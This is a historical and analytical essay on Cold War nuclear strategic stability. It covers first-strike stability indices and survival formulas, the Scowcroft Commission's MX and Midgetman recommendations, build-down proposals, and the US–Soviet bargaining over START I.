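The index was less alarming than the silo figures. Kent and colleagues concluded in 1988 that American and Soviet forces showed no undue first-strike instability, and Kent and Thaler called first-strike stability robust in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* (1990). Either side could still expect heavy retaliation from weapons that survived its attack. A ratio of 4.8 Soviet warheads per American silo therefore seriously threatened the silos, but it didn't by itself give Soviet leaders a good reason to start a war.

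Kent and colleagues found that cutting arsenals did little for stability by itself and might reduce it, because the types of weapon and the way a country bases them matter more than the total number of weapons. For example, a treaty that removes submarines takes away some of the best-protected weapons unless the country keeps a larger share of its remaining submarines at sea.

Kent's team also found that putting forces on alert in a crisis improves the index, because submarines at sea and bombers ready to take off are harder to destroy. This conflicts with the older worry that readiness looks like preparation to attack. The index can't be used to settle the disagreement because it measures how much would survive, not how the other side would interpret the alert. According to the RAND memoir, the same logic implies that some cheating on treaties would be stabilising, because an enemy cannot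 target missiles it cannot find. Kent's team decided not to emphasise that result.

Canavan modelled two identical forces with no submarines, so every missile was open to attack, and used one side's fraction as his index. With 1,000 missiles a side and a kill probability of 0.6, three-warhead missiles scored about 0.6 and single-warhead missiles about 1. At 100 missiles a side, the two scores were within about 10 percent of each other, which suggests that removing warheads from missiles matters less in very small forces. Changing the weight each side gave to damaging its enemy had little effect on the three-warhead force's score.

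The choice of index can affect the results more. According to Canavan, American analysts mainly used either the ratio of the two costs or their difference, which usually gave similar results. Some Russian analysts used only the cost of going second, which gave very different results and, in his view, led to logical inconsistencies.

### What the calculations leave out

Warheads per aimpoint and the exchange ratio, as usually calculated for silos, leave out submarines, where warheads can also be concentrated. Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* examined this problem in a Reagan proposal to limit each side to between 2,500 and 3,000 warheads on submarines. It estimated that the United States would have to cut its fleet to 15 boats or fewer and could keep at most ten at sea, compared with 25 to 30 at the time. If the Soviets got better at hunting submarines, each boat they found would then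 be a larger loss.

Mobile missiles need a different formula, because the attacker doesn't know where to aim. At the same Harvard and MIT seminar, two professors proposed that each side keep its mobile ICBMs inside an area of 2,500 square kilometres. Kent assumed that an attacker would spread its warheads over the whole area, with one warhead on each missile. The fraction of missiles that survives is then

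e^(−aN/A),

where a is the area one warhead destroys, N is the number of attacking warheads and A is the deployment area. He set a at 3.5 square kilometres and asked whether both sides could expect 300 missiles to survive.

The two countries could not both meet the goal. Against 800 attackers, a country would need 919 missiles, and if it built them, its rival would need even more. With equal forces, the expected number of survivors never exceeds about 263, however many missiles both sides build, because each new missile is also a new attacker. Enlarging the area to 3,000 square kilometres raises that maximum to about 315, and equal forces of roughly 600 to 1,200 missiles then meet the goal. A rule keeping the area small would have made inspection easier but both forces less secure.

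The silo formulas also assume that every working warhead gets through. The RAND memoir gives an invented case in which each country's missile defences can stop 3,800 warheads. If the Soviet Union strikes first, 1,200 of the 5,000 warheads it aims at American silos get through. The United States has 3,800 left to retaliate with, and the Soviet defence stops all of them. If the United States strikes first, none of its 1,500 silo-killing warheads gets through, and 3,200 Soviet warheads get past its defence in retaliation. Equal defences would therefore give only the Soviet Union a strong reason to go first. Kent and Thaler concluded that nationwide defences built in competition with the other side's missiles would generally weaken first-strike stability.

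Launch on warning can make the silo calculation irrelevant. If the defender fires its missiles before the attack lands, the 200 warheads in the worked example destroy 100 empty silos and the exchange ratio is zero. An attacker has to consider that possibility. But a government that relies on launch on warning may launch because of a false alarm, and none of these measures includes that danger.

These calculations also leave out the command system. A surviving missile is useless for retaliation if nobody can send the order to fire it. If an attack on headquarters and communications leaves only an even chance that the order gets through, the expected retaliation from 200 surviving warheads falls to 100. Counting only the surviving weapons therefore overstates the victim's ability to retaliate. It may also understate how tempted the victim's leaders would be to launch early if they expected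 such an attack.

Finally, the calculation omits uncertainty about performance. The commission acknowledged that Soviet missiles might be somewhat less accurate in war than on the test range. Suppose the median miss distance in the ten-warhead example were 50 percent larger than expected. K would fall from 0.8 to 0.6, and two warheads per silo would destroy 84 silos instead of 96. The attack would still destroy most of the silos, but about 160 warheads would survive instead of 40.

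Random misses tend to average out over 100 silos, but a mistaken estimate of accuracy affects every shot the same way. No government had ever fired hundreds of missiles at another country's silos, so an attacker could not know how far off its estimate was until it had started the war.

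## The Scowcroft Commission's case for single-warhead missiles

Ronald Reagan appointed the President's Commission on Strategic Forces because Congress would not pay for the MX, a land-based missile with ten accurate warheads. The Air Force had opened an office for the missile in 1974. According to the State Department's *Modernizing Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a 1986 history of the programme, the MX was supposed to both threaten Soviet silos and survive a Soviet attack. These aims conflicted. The Air Force chose a missile wide enough to carry a heavy payload, but its width made it hard to move on land and too big for a submarine's launch tubes.

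Jimmy Carter's answer was to shuttle the missiles among a much larger number of shelters, so that an attacker would have to hit all of them. Reagan dropped that plan. In November 1982 he proposed putting 100 missiles in 100 hardened silos packed close together in Wyoming, on the theory that the first Soviet warheads to explode would destroy the ones arriving behind them. The scheme was known as "dense pack", and its critics soon called it "dunce pack". Steven Miller (1983), in *Leaning on Scowcroft*, recounts that the House of Representatives voted 245 to 176 on 7 December against any money for production. Congress also prohibited flight tests until both houses had approved a permanent basing plan, as Reagan noted in the directive that set up the commission, the White House's *The Peacekeeper Program Assessment* (1983). (Peacekeeper was the official name for the MX.)

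The directive, dated 3 January 1983, asked for a comparison of basing schemes and alternative missiles, but the commission also had a political problem to solve. Miller, who worked on security policy at Harvard, pointed out that Reagan was not going to give up the MX and that at least 30 representatives would have to change their votes. After earlier panels failed to find a technical fix, Scowcroft's bipartisan group looked for a compromise.

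### From accurate warheads to smaller missiles

The commission thought officials had expected one missile to do too much. For years, they had tried to recover all the advantages of the 1960s Minuteman, including its safety in a silo, with a few large missiles in one kind of base. They had done so under treaties that limited launchers, while Soviet warheads became more numerous and more accurate. The commission called this problem "virtually insoluble" and set out to change the requirements.

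The commission began its argument with the growing accuracy of missiles. It expected that warheads without any homing device would eventually land within perhaps a few hundred feet of their targets, and that warheads with one would land even closer. Engineers had promising ideas for much stronger silos, and the commission wanted that research to continue because such silos would protect missiles for some years longer. But it expected warheads to eventually become accurate enough to destroy even those silos.

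If silos will become vulnerable whatever their owner does, the owner can limit the loss by putting fewer warheads in each. An attacker firing at single-warhead missiles can destroy at most one warhead for each warhead it uses. A small missile can also be carried on a vehicle. The commission liked the idea of using several kinds of base at once, because each would require a different attack. Mobile launchers strong enough to withstand a nearby explosion could stay on military reservations in peacetime, while unprotected ones would have to be spread across the country before a crisis began.

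The commission applied the same reasoning to submarines. It recommended research on smaller boats that would each carry fewer missiles than the new Trident class, in case Soviet forces learned to find the Tridents.

Treaties had to change too, because a limit on launchers discourages countries from spreading their warheads across more missiles. The American position in the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START) had this fault. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), it would have allowed each side about 5,000 warheads on no more than 850 land- and sea-based missiles. A country that wanted all 5,000 would need nearly six on each missile. If it switched entirely to single-warhead missiles, it could have only 850 warheads.

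For this reason, the commission wanted treaties to limit warheads instead. It said that a treaty counting a Soviet SS-18 and a small single-warhead missile as equals would be "destabilizing in the extreme". Reagan accepted the criticism, and on 8 June 1983 he said he had told his negotiators to relax the limit of 850 (Reagan 1983, *Remarks Announcing Changes in the United States Position*).

The commission also cared more about what kind of forces each side had than about reducing them quickly. It favoured fewer warheads, mainly to save money, but opposed cuts that would leave either side with so few launchers that an attacker could easily target them all. This was an awkward position in 1983, when many Americans wanted a freeze on all nuclear weapons. A freeze would have stopped new MIRVed missiles, but it would also have stopped the small missile and left the existing silos just as vulnerable.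 By the commission's reasoning, it was a bad choice, even though it was simple and would have taken effect sooner.

### Three recommendations in one package

In April 1983, the commission recommended putting 100 MX missiles in existing Minuteman silos, designing a single-warhead missile of about 15 tons, and negotiating treaties that would encourage both sides to move to single-warhead missiles. All its members agreed that no part of the programme could succeed alone.

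The MX weighed nearly 100 tons. The small missile, soon called Midgetman, was to enter full-scale development in 1987 and service in the early 1990s. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus* (1983) gives the throw-weights as about 1,000 pounds for the small missile, 2,350 for the Minuteman III and 8,300 for the MX. Some experts in Congress doubted that 1,000 pounds was enough for both an accurate guidance system and a warhead big enough to destroy a Soviet silo. Albert Gore, then a congressman, had been arguing for small single-warhead missiles before the commission existed.

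The commission's main military reason for still building the MX was the Soviet lead in the ability to destroy hardened targets quickly, which it feared Moscow might exploit in a crisis over Europe. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, told Congress that most of the Soviet ICBM force would be largely safe from retaliation for the first few hours of a nuclear war.

The commission said that 100 missiles would threaten some hardened targets but would be too few to attack every Soviet silo. That was true, since their 1,000 warheads could not cover nearly 1,400 silos even once. But 1,000 warheads were enough to aim three at each of the 308 silos holding SS-18s, which could still give Soviet commanders a reason to fire their most valuable missiles early.

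### Build-down

The commission gave a direction for arms control but left the numbers to others. Senators William Cohen, Sam Nunn and Charles Percy proposed a mechanism called build-down, under which a country that deployed new warheads had to remove a larger number of old ones. They put the first version to Reagan in a letter of 29 April, which the State Department's *Editorial Note* summarises. It required the removal of two old warheads for each new one. Arsenals would shrink as governments modernised them, but the ratio was the same whether the new warhead went on a small missile or an MX.

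The senators corrected this in a letter to Scowcroft on 9 September. (Reagan had extended the commission until January 1984 to advise him.) They proposed rates that would favour small single-warhead missiles and penalise MIRVed ones (Reagan Library 1983). For example, a country might have to destroy three warheads for each new warhead it put on a MIRVed ICBM. The senators also wanted an immediate ceiling on missile warheads, and they did not want a treaty to prohibit anything that made weapons harder to destroy.

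The senators called the scheme a "double build-down" because it would reduce two totals. Each side would cut its missile warheads from between 8,000 and 9,000 to about 5,000. Each would also cut the overall destructive capacity of its missiles and bombers by about half, possibly measured by Glenn Kent's method, which combined warheads, throw-weight and bomber capacity in one number. Each government could choose its own forces within these totals. The senators thought negotiations would fail as long as each side tried to design the other's arsenal.

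Each year a country would have to cut either a fixed percentage or the amount its new weapons required, whichever was larger. Without the fixed percentage, a country that built nothing new would not have to remove anything. This mattered because Soviet missiles were generally newer. Reagan's advisers warned that without that minimum, Moscow could avoid the cuts by putting off new weapons for several years.

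Reagan adopted much of the plan on 4 October. The White House's *U.S. Approach to START Negotiations* (1983) told his negotiators to propose cutting missile warheads by 5 percent a year until each side had 5,000. They could also begin discussing two-for-one replacement rates for MIRVed ICBMs and three-for-two rates for submarine missiles. The table applies each version of the idea to 1,000 new warheads, the number on 100 MX missiles.

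| Proposal in 1983 | Type of new warhead | Old warheads removed per new one | Removed for 1,000 new warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senators, April | Any | 2 | 2,000 |
| Senators, September (example) | MIRVed ICBM | 3 | 3,000 |
| Reagan, October | MIRVed ICBM | 2 | 2,000 |
| Reagan, October | SLBM | 1.5 | 1,500 |

At the September rate, deploying the full MX force would have required the United States to retire more warheads than its entire ICBM force carried, so it would have had to give up submarine warheads as well, which were its safest. The rates discouraged a government from building the wrong new weapons but didn't stop it from retiring old ones it should have kept.

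A briefing paper attached to William Clark's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* warned that the United States would have trouble telling a new Soviet missile from a modified old one. For that reason, the paper favored using the annual percentage alone. The October directive kept replacement rates in the proposal, but officials had to settle definitions and verification rules before giving the Soviet side a detailed version.

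By the SALT counting rules each side had about 8,800 missile warheads, so cutting 5 percent of that number, or 440, each year would bring it down to 5,000 in a little over eight years. But the United States actually had about 7,300 deployed and the Soviet Union about 7,900. The drafters expected critics to say that the first 1,500 American warheads on the list did not exist. They defended the higher figure because it was based on what each type of missile had carried in tests, which the other side could check.

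The same paper explains why the administration took up the idea. According to the paper, the American position needed no fundamental change and there was little sign that Moscow would respond, but Congress would want some form of build-down before it voted for new weapons. This is a reason to be careful about treating the October proposal as proof that the whole administration had accepted the commission's reasoning, though it doesn't make the mechanism a bad one. Reagan also added James Woolsey, a member of the commission, to the negotiating team (Reagan Library, 1983). The two countries did not sign a START treaty until 1991.

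### Ten warheads in a vulnerable silo

The most obvious problem with the package was the MX. The commission recommended putting 100 of these missiles, each with many warheads, in silos that an enemy could destroy, after explaining at length why nobody should do so.

Apart from the old Titan missiles, which the Air Force was already retiring, the American land-based force had 2,100 warheads in 1,000 Minuteman silos. Replacing 100 three-warhead Minuteman IIIs with ten-warhead MXs would raise the total to 2,800 warheads in the same silos. The average target value would rise from 2.1 to 2.8 warheads per silo, and more than a third of the warheads would sit in a tenth of the silos. The MXs would match the 100 ten-warhead missiles in the earlier worked example, where 200 attacking warheads destroyed 960.

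The commission replied that the silos should not be judged on their own, because the timing of a Soviet attack would either let the bombers escape or give the president at least 15 minutes to fire the ICBMs.

This is a good answer to the fear that the Soviet Union could disarm the United States. Miller, who disliked the rest of the package, credited the commission with putting that fear in proportion. But the attack still destroys the MX missiles in their silos when the bombers escape. If the bombers don't escape, the missiles avoid destruction only if the president launches them in time.

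The commission stressed that this would be a launch after nuclear explosions on American soil, which is much safer than launching on a radar signal that might be false. But in its glossary, it defined stability partly as not feeling compelled to launch weapons to avoid losing them. A president with 1,000 warheads in 100 silos and 15 minutes to decide would feel that pressure. With single-warhead missiles, the president would risk losing fewer warheads by waiting.

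The commission admitted that its argument did not cover every attack. Soviet planners might send thousands of warheads at the missile fields and deliberately leave the bomber bases alone at first. For that case, the commission relied on the other American forces and on how uncertain such an attack would be. It added the condition that the United States had to be working on an ICBM that could survive in the long run.

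Some conservatives thought this was too relaxed. Robert Foelber, in the Heritage Foundation's *One Cheer for the Scowcroft Commission* (1983), praised the small missile but objected to the wait. He argued that submarines and bombers could not replace survivable ICBMs. A submarine that fired a few of its missiles might give away its position, and bombers would lose their bases and have to be used within about eight hours. He wanted the small missile before the end of the 1980s and noted that the first American ICBM had taken only four years from approval to deployment. He also suggested hiding the MX among several hundred hardened shelters. The commission had conceded that multiple shelters would protect it reasonably well, but local opposition to using the land they required had been strong.

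Foelber and Miller disagreed about whether vulnerable silos were an emergency. Foelber thought they were and accepted the MX as a stopgap. Miller thought the commission had shown they were not, so he saw little reason to hurry a new missile into them.

### Did Moscow need an incentive?

The commission also replied that the Soviet Union would never give up its large missiles unless the United States had something similar to trade. It pointed to the 1972 ABM Treaty, which it believed the United States had obtained only by having its own missile defence programme and deciding to deploy it. Cancelling the MX would remove the one new American ICBM that could be ready in the 1980s.

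Miller called this reasoning plausible and "impossible to disprove". He was less sure that the MX had to be the incentive, since the United States had many other weapons in service or under development. The two countries had reached both SALT I and SALT II even though their forces were far from symmetrical. If Soviet leaders insisted on a balance, he doubted that 100 MX missiles would impress a country with more than 600 large ones. Air & Space Forces Magazine was more favorable to the package, but it too found no explanation of why Moscow would accept new rules that took away its advantage.

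The MX could also influence Soviet forces more indirectly, by threatening Soviet silos and so pushing the Soviet Union towards smaller mobile missiles. The paper for Clark's meeting listed this as one of the missile's purposes. By 1988 the Soviet Union was deploying the SS-25, which carried one warhead and moved by road. But it was also deploying the MIRVed SS-24 on railways, and Soviet engineers had been testing both types before the commission reported. They may have been reacting to American plans that were already public, or solving the same problem that the commission had noticed.

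The remaining arguments for the MX were weaker. The commission worried that cancelling the missile after spending more than $5 billion on it would make the United States look irresolute. Miller replied that the same argument applied to any weapon under development, and that Americans had not thought less of Soviet resolve when Moscow decided against buying the SS-16.

He pointed to the Trident II, a submarine missile due in the late 1980s that would be accurate enough to hit hardened targets and much harder to destroy than the MX. The commission supported that missile too, so its case for the MX rested largely on timing and on the prompt control that ICBMs allowed. Those advantages were real, but they were small compared with the risk of putting ten warheads in each vulnerable silo.

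### The price of spreading out

Small missiles need more launchers and more guidance systems, and the commission accepted that this would normally mean higher operating costs. Carrying the 2,150 warheads then on American ICBMs would have taken 2,150 small missiles, about twice as many missiles as the country had.

The commission's own budget made the package look cheaper than dense pack. In billions of 1982 dollars, for the financial years 1984 to 1988:

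| Programme | Five-year cost |
|---|---|
| 100 MX in closely spaced silos | 22.9 |
| 100 MX in Minuteman silos | 14.6 |
| Small missile and research on basing | 5.3 |
| The commission's package | 19.9 |

The saving of $3 billion came from using old silos instead of building better-protected ones. The $5.3 billion for the small missile would pay for research and development, since the first missiles would not enter service until 1993. The commission warned of large costs after 1988, which it could not estimate because they depended on how many missiles the country built and where it put them.

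They also depended on Soviet agreement to limit warheads, because without a limit the Soviet Union could add warheads to large missiles more cheaply than the United States could build small missiles and launchers. The commission hoped that treaties would bring the totals down far enough for a small number of Midgetman missiles to suffice. Miller saw a danger in this because Congress was being asked to accept the MX immediately in exchange for a missile that the Pentagon did not much want and a treaty that Reagan could not promise.

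The administration then made Midgetman harder to justify. By 1988 it was asking the Soviet Union to agree to ban all mobile missiles, even though Midgetman was supposed to be mobile and officials were also planning to put 50 more MXs on trains. Record found this baffling, and wondered whether the proposal was a bargaining position or a sign that the administration had given up on getting the money for Midgetman. He thought it would be a poor bargaining position, because it asked Moscow to scrap missiles already deployed in return for one that the United States had not built.

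Verification was a more respectable reason for the ban on mobile missiles, since a launcher that an attacker can't find is also hard for an inspector to count. The commission's idea of keeping hardened launchers on military reservations might have helped by confining them to known areas in peacetime. Record thought the ban would be hard to verify too. He wanted 250 to 500 Midgetmans instead, which would have given an attacker far more targets than a few dozen MXs. START I eventually allowed mobile missiles.

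### What became of the two missiles

Reagan endorsed the commission's proposals on 19 April 1983, but Congress later cut the planned MX force in half. The missiles all went into silos. The first ten entered service in Wyoming in 1986, and the U.S. Air Force's *Martin Marietta LGM-118A Peacekeeper* puts the total at 50 by 1988.

Midgetman moved more slowly. Reagan authorised full-scale development in December 1986, and according to the U.S. Space Force the programme barely survived a shortage of money in 1988. Its support in Congress earned it the nickname "the congressman", but the Air Force preferred the MX. Engineers also had trouble designing a launcher that could drive through snow, rain and the effects of nuclear explosions and still fire at a moment's notice. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported a failure in flight in May 1989 and an aborted launch in November 1990. The missile made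 its first fully successful flight on 18 April 1991.

By that September the United States had spent $3 billion on Midgetman and flown it three times, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Decides to Spare Midgetman*. George H. W. Bush kept the missile that month, but work on its mobile launcher stopped, according to Military Periscope's *MGM-134A ICBM*. A Midgetman in a silo would still have been a low-value target, but as easy to find as a Minuteman. Bush cancelled Midgetman in January 1992, on the grounds that the end of the Cold War had reduced the danger.

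The MX outlived it by more than thirteen years. The Air Force retired the last one on 19 September 2005. At the ceremony, one official called the missile "a great stabilizing force", according to the Arms Control Association's *United States Retires MX Missile*. The commission had been willing to put the MX in vulnerable silos only while the country developed something safer to follow it.

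## The case that the stability measure favoured the United States

The commission's argument applied to any country's missiles with many warheads in vulnerable silos, but in the 1991 START I treaty it was used mainly against Soviet missiles. The historian James Cameron argues in *Negotiating Primacy* (Texas National Security Review, March 2025) that Washington wanted this. On his reading, American officials used "strategic stability", which covers both crisis stability and arms-race stability, to justify cutting the Soviet weapons they feared most. They kept their own accurate submarine missiles and cruise missiles largely free of limits, although those could also destroy Soviet forces in a first strike.

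### Nitze and throw-weight

In the early 1970s, most of the American officials who talked about stability wanted to restrain both sides. Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation to SALT I, wanted limits on MIRVs and on missile defences. Officials who hoped to keep the American lead in those technologies began to talk about stability only during the SALT II talks, once the Soviet Union could put MIRVs on its large ICBMs. In February 1974, American officials warned that a Soviet advantage in throw-weight, previously "strategically meaningless", could now let Moscow attack American forces.

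Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defence and SALT I negotiator, made this argument famous in a *Foreign Affairs* article of January 1976. *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter of James Graham Wilson's biography of Nitze (2024), sets out the steps. Soviet missiles destroy the American ICBMs while killing relatively few civilians. The president can then either surrender or attack Soviet cities with submarine missiles and bombers, but Soviet leaders have already evacuated or sheltered the people there and still have enough weapons to destroy American cities. Nitze thought surrender extremely unlikely, but he worried that Soviet leaders would see the possibility too and take more risks in a crisis.

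He concentrated on throw-weight because a missile that can lift more can carry more warheads. In March 1977 he wrote to Jimmy Carter that going below either of the Vladivostok ceilings, 2,400 launchers or 1,320 MIRVed launchers, would increase the danger unless Soviet throw-weight also fell substantially. The commission later made a similar point about cutting launchers.

Nitze's case was weak because it dealt mainly with American silos, which held only about a quarter of American strategic warheads. At a meeting with Carter in July 1976, he cited a calculation that by the mid-1980s American retaliation would kill only 4.5 percent of the Soviet population. Cyrus Vance, Harold Brown and others objected that this was a worst case, based on doubtful assumptions about Soviet civil defence and American targeting. Wilson suggests that Nitze may have confused strategic stability with "US strategic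 stability", because he thought the world was safer when the United States was ahead.

Ronald Reagan used a similar test. In April 1982 he told his National Security Council that land-based missiles were the sudden threat, because bombers took 12 hours to arrive and submarine missiles were less accurate. That was a fair description at the time, but the United States was already developing stealth aircraft and better guidance for its submarine missiles.

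Politics also mattered, because the campaign for a nuclear freeze was growing and Alexander Haig, the secretary of state, wanted a dramatic proposal to put Reagan "on the side of the Angels". On 9 May Reagan proposed cutting each side to about 5,000 missile warheads, with at most half of them on ICBMs. By the commission's figures for 1983, the United States had about 2,150 ICBM warheads, so it already met the limit of 2,500. The Soviet Union had more than 5,000 and would have had to remove over half. The United States would also have had to give up about 2,150 missile warheads in total, but could have chosen which ones.

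### What Moscow meant by stability

Soviet planners worried about their silos. Yuri Mozzhorin, who ran a missile research institute, told Leonid Brezhnev that only a guaranteed retaliatory strike would deter an attack, and from 1974 the Soviet Union put its new missiles in much stronger silos. According to *Negotiating Primacy*, American analysts estimated that as many as 650 Soviet ICBMs could survive an American first strike, but even with these silos the real figure in 1979 was about 300. The MX, the Trident II submarine missile and new cruise missiles would reduce that number further, and a missile defence might then stop many of the missiles that were left.

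The Soviet side therefore wanted to limit missile defences and new accurate weapons. In 1982 it proposed banning cruise missiles with ranges above 600 kilometres and allowing each side only four to six of its newest missile submarines. It did not yet justify these limits with a theory of stability, and preferred its old slogan of equality and equal security. But Brezhnev called Reagan's focus on ICBMs "one-sided", and in 1986 a Soviet general said that the Americans had "discovered a new concept of stability, namely, Soviet heavy missiles".

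The Soviet position was closer to that of Schelling and Halperin, who had recommended limits on accuracy and on defences. It was also self-serving, because it protected the SS-18, the most threatening missile in the Soviet force, and restricted the technologies in which the United States led. Limiting new submarines would even have restricted some of the weapons that were hardest to destroy. Cameron concludes that both governments used stability as "rhetorical window dressing" for what they already wanted.

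### From the opening positions to START I

In January 1985 the two governments agreed that new talks should strengthen strategic stability, without agreeing on what that meant. *Negotiating Primacy* compares their opening positions with the treaty they signed in July 1991:

| | American position, 1985 | Soviet position, 1985 | START I, 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy ICBMs | Stricter limits than on other weapons | No stricter limits | Stricter limits: 154 missiles and 1,540 warheads |
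| Air-launched cruise missiles | Allow | Ban if range exceeds 600 km | Allowed, and only partly counted |
| Sea-launched cruise missiles | No limits | Ban if range exceeds 600 km | Separate pledges of no more than 880 nuclear ones each, without verification |
| Mobile ICBMs | Ban | Allow | Allowed, with up to 1,100 warheads |
| Missile defence | No new limits | New limits as a condition for other cuts | No new limits |

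Cameron counts three of these as American wins, mobile ICBMs as a Soviet win, and sea-launched cruise missiles as a compromise that leaned towards the United States.

The Soviet Union at first offered large overall cuts that would have let it keep all 308 SS-18s. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to halve that number to 154, which at ten warheads each gave the limit of 1,540 warheads. In December 1987 the two sides agreed that each could have 4,900 ballistic-missile warheads, only 100 more than the United States had asked for. The final treaty also banned new types of heavy ICBM and any increase in the throw-weight of existing ones. The United States had no heavy ICBMs, so it gave up nothing by accepting these rules.

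The American numbers came from fairly simple arithmetic. The State Department's *Notes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*, from 1985, explain one set of options. A limit of 4,500 missile warheads was about half of the Soviet total of 8,900. Adding 1,500 air-launched cruise missiles gave 6,000, and half of that gave 3,000 ICBM warheads. This arithmetic did not include an estimate of how many weapons would survive an attack.

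Halving the SS-18 force reduced the threat to American silos more than the threat to Soviet ones. It removed 1,540 warheads that could have hit American targets, but each remaining SS-18 was as attractive a target as before. On the earlier assumption of two warheads per silo, each with a 0.8 chance of success, an attacker would have used 616 warheads to destroy about 2,960 before the cut, and 308 to destroy about 1,480 after it. The exchange ratio is 4.8 in both cases.

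The Soviet Union got almost nothing on missile defence. In May 1986 it proposed that both countries promise to stay in the ABM Treaty for 15 to 20 years. At Reykjavik Gorbachev reduced this to ten years, on condition that research on space-based defences stayed in the laboratory. Reagan refused that condition. His directive after the summit, the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 250*, records the "great emphasis" Gorbachev put on the promise not to withdraw.

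In September 1989 Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, told the Americans that Moscow would sign a treaty on offensive weapons without a new agreement on defences. Moscow settled for a unilateral statement that American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty could be grounds for leaving START I. Russia raised this complaint again over START II.

### Bombers that carried more than they counted for

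At Reykjavik the two sides agreed that a bomber without long-range cruise missiles would count as one warhead, however many bombs or short-range missiles it carried. They took much longer to agree on bombers with long-range cruise missiles. The Soviet Union wanted to count the maximum number of missiles each type of aircraft could hold. The United States replied that bombers did not normally fly with a full load, and proposed counting six missiles per aircraft, and later ten.

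The treaty counted each of the first 150 American cruise-missile bombers as ten warheads, although a B-52 could carry 20 cruise missiles. Those bombers could therefore carry 3,000 missiles but count as only 1,500 warheads. The treaty undercounted Soviet bombers in a similar way. Each of the first 180 counted as eight warheads but could carry 16 missiles, so up to 2,880 missiles would count as 1,440 warheads.

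These allowances look almost equal, but the Soviet Union could not afford to use all of its own. In an internal analysis, Soviet analysts expected Moscow to deploy about 1,600 such missiles and noted that Washington understood this. Counting every weapon, they estimated that under a nominal limit of 6,000 warheads the United States could deploy 8,336 and the Soviet Union 7,380, an American lead of 956, or about 13 percent. American officials thought the gap could be wider, with up to 9,500 American warheads and about 7,000 Soviet ones. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said he was "not sure" he could explain why Moscow had accepted the rule for bombers without cruise missiles.

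Someone who wants parity in warheads should object to this, but someone who worries about a surprise attack has less reason to, because bombers are slow and a government can call them back. The loose treatment of sea-launched cruise missiles can't be defended this way, because these missiles fly low and could give little warning. The United States planned to put large numbers of conventional ones on about 100 submarines and 90 ships, and said that nobody could tell them apart from nuclear ones. It rejected a Soviet offer of a combined limit of 1,000 on the two kinds. It still withdrew its nuclear sea-launched cruise missiles from day-to-day service in September 1991, two months after signing START I.

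### What American officials said in private

In the declassified records, some officials are frank about their motives. "We are nice guys, Mr. President," Crowe told Reagan in October 1987, and added that the aim was to "affect their force structure". At another White House meeting, in February 1988, a participant complained that Congress was blocking American missiles and concluded that "equitable and stabilizing limits" on ballistic missiles would therefore benefit the United States (minutes held by the CIA, 1988).

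A 1987 State Department paper, which James Timbie's *Note From the Special Assistant to the Deputy Secretary of State* passed to George Shultz, Haig's successor, is more detailed. The United States was then proposing a limit of 1,650 warheads on heavy ICBMs and other ICBMs with many warheads. The paper says that negotiators had added this limit "for tactical reasons" and that it would sharply constrain the Soviets "with little effect on the US". It recommended eventually replacing the limit with one on heavy ICBMs alone. The broader limit would at least have covered the American ten-warhead MX, while the narrower one, which became part of START I, applied only to Soviet missiles.

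The Joint Chiefs also strongly resisted applying the proposed limit on ICBM warheads to submarine missiles, since they might want more of those later. But the paper gives reasons other than tactics for some American positions. It correctly says that heavy ICBMs were the main Soviet threat to American silos, and it defends the overall limit on missile warheads as a matter of equality. Without that limit, the Soviet Union could have used its allowance mostly for missiles, and the United States would have had to accept fewer missile warheads or give up bomber weapons.

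The most damaging evidence concerns mobile missiles. Officials admitted that these were potentially much more survivable than missiles in silos, but complained that the United States had "no ability to effectively target" the Soviet ones and was unlikely to gain it soon. By Schelling and Halperin's reasoning, that inability was a good reason to allow mobile missiles.

The Pentagon was looking for a way to attack "relocatable targets". In *Memorandum From John Douglass of the National Security Council Staff*, Douglass told Reagan's national security adviser that two officials were privately embarrassed by a vague Pentagon report on the subject. He said the long-term solution would be very expensive and that nobody had assessed it properly.

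At least one outsider besides Jeffrey Record objected to the ban at the time. A 1987 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times said that the American proposal "opts for improved targeting instead of improved survivability".

The administration's public reason for the ban was verification. According to the State Department paper, inspectors could count deployed missiles with some confidence but might never find ones in secret storage. *Mobile Missile Deal Is Shot Full of Holes*, published in the Los Angeles Times in 1989, argued that no limit on mobile missiles could be verified. But officials also complained about targeting, which suggests that verification was not their only concern.

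By November 1987 the Defense Department was the only agency that still opposed accepting mobile missiles. The administration held out for Soviet concessions on other issues until March 1988, when Shultz told Shevardnadze that the United States might accept mobile missiles with adequate verification. START I confined them to bases of no more than five square kilometres, each holding at most ten missiles. They could disperse over as much as 125,000 square kilometres, but only after their owner notified the other side.

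The formula from Kent's mobile-missile example shows roughly how much these rules mattered. If each warhead destroys 3.5 square kilometres, two warheads would destroy about three quarters of the missiles in a five-square-kilometre base. If the missiles had spread over the whole deployment area and the attacker did not know where they were, destroying half of them would take nearly 25,000 warheads. Under START I, then, a mobile missile was about as easy to hit as one in a silo until it dispersed, and very safe afterwards. In a crisis the Soviet Union would have needed to disperse its missiles early, and the United States might have taken that for preparation to attack.

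### The American side of the argument

The SS-18 deserved much of the attention it got, because a ten-warhead missile in a silo would rank near the top in any even-handed test of first-strike danger.

The focus on ICBMs also made more sense in the 1970s than later. A Defense Department history reports that James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, thought American submarine missiles were too weak and inaccurate to destroy Soviet silos. While that was true, it was reasonable to treat Soviet ICBMs as the bigger problem, but the argument weakened as the Trident II approached service.

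In 1988, *Strategic Forces at the Brink of START*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, predicted that the American deterrent would grow stronger even if Reagan got deep cuts, and that the United States would have "superaccurate warheads" that could threaten the hardest Soviet targets. American officials kept applying a rule suited to the weapons of 1974 after they had started replacing those weapons.

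Some Soviet officials wanted the same change. Foreign Ministry experts thought a force built around MIRVed missiles in silos was increasingly vulnerable and therefore destabilising. They supported concessions that would move it towards mobile missiles, submarines and bombers. This is probably the best evidence that the American argument was more than a pretext, because these officials had no interest in helping Washington.

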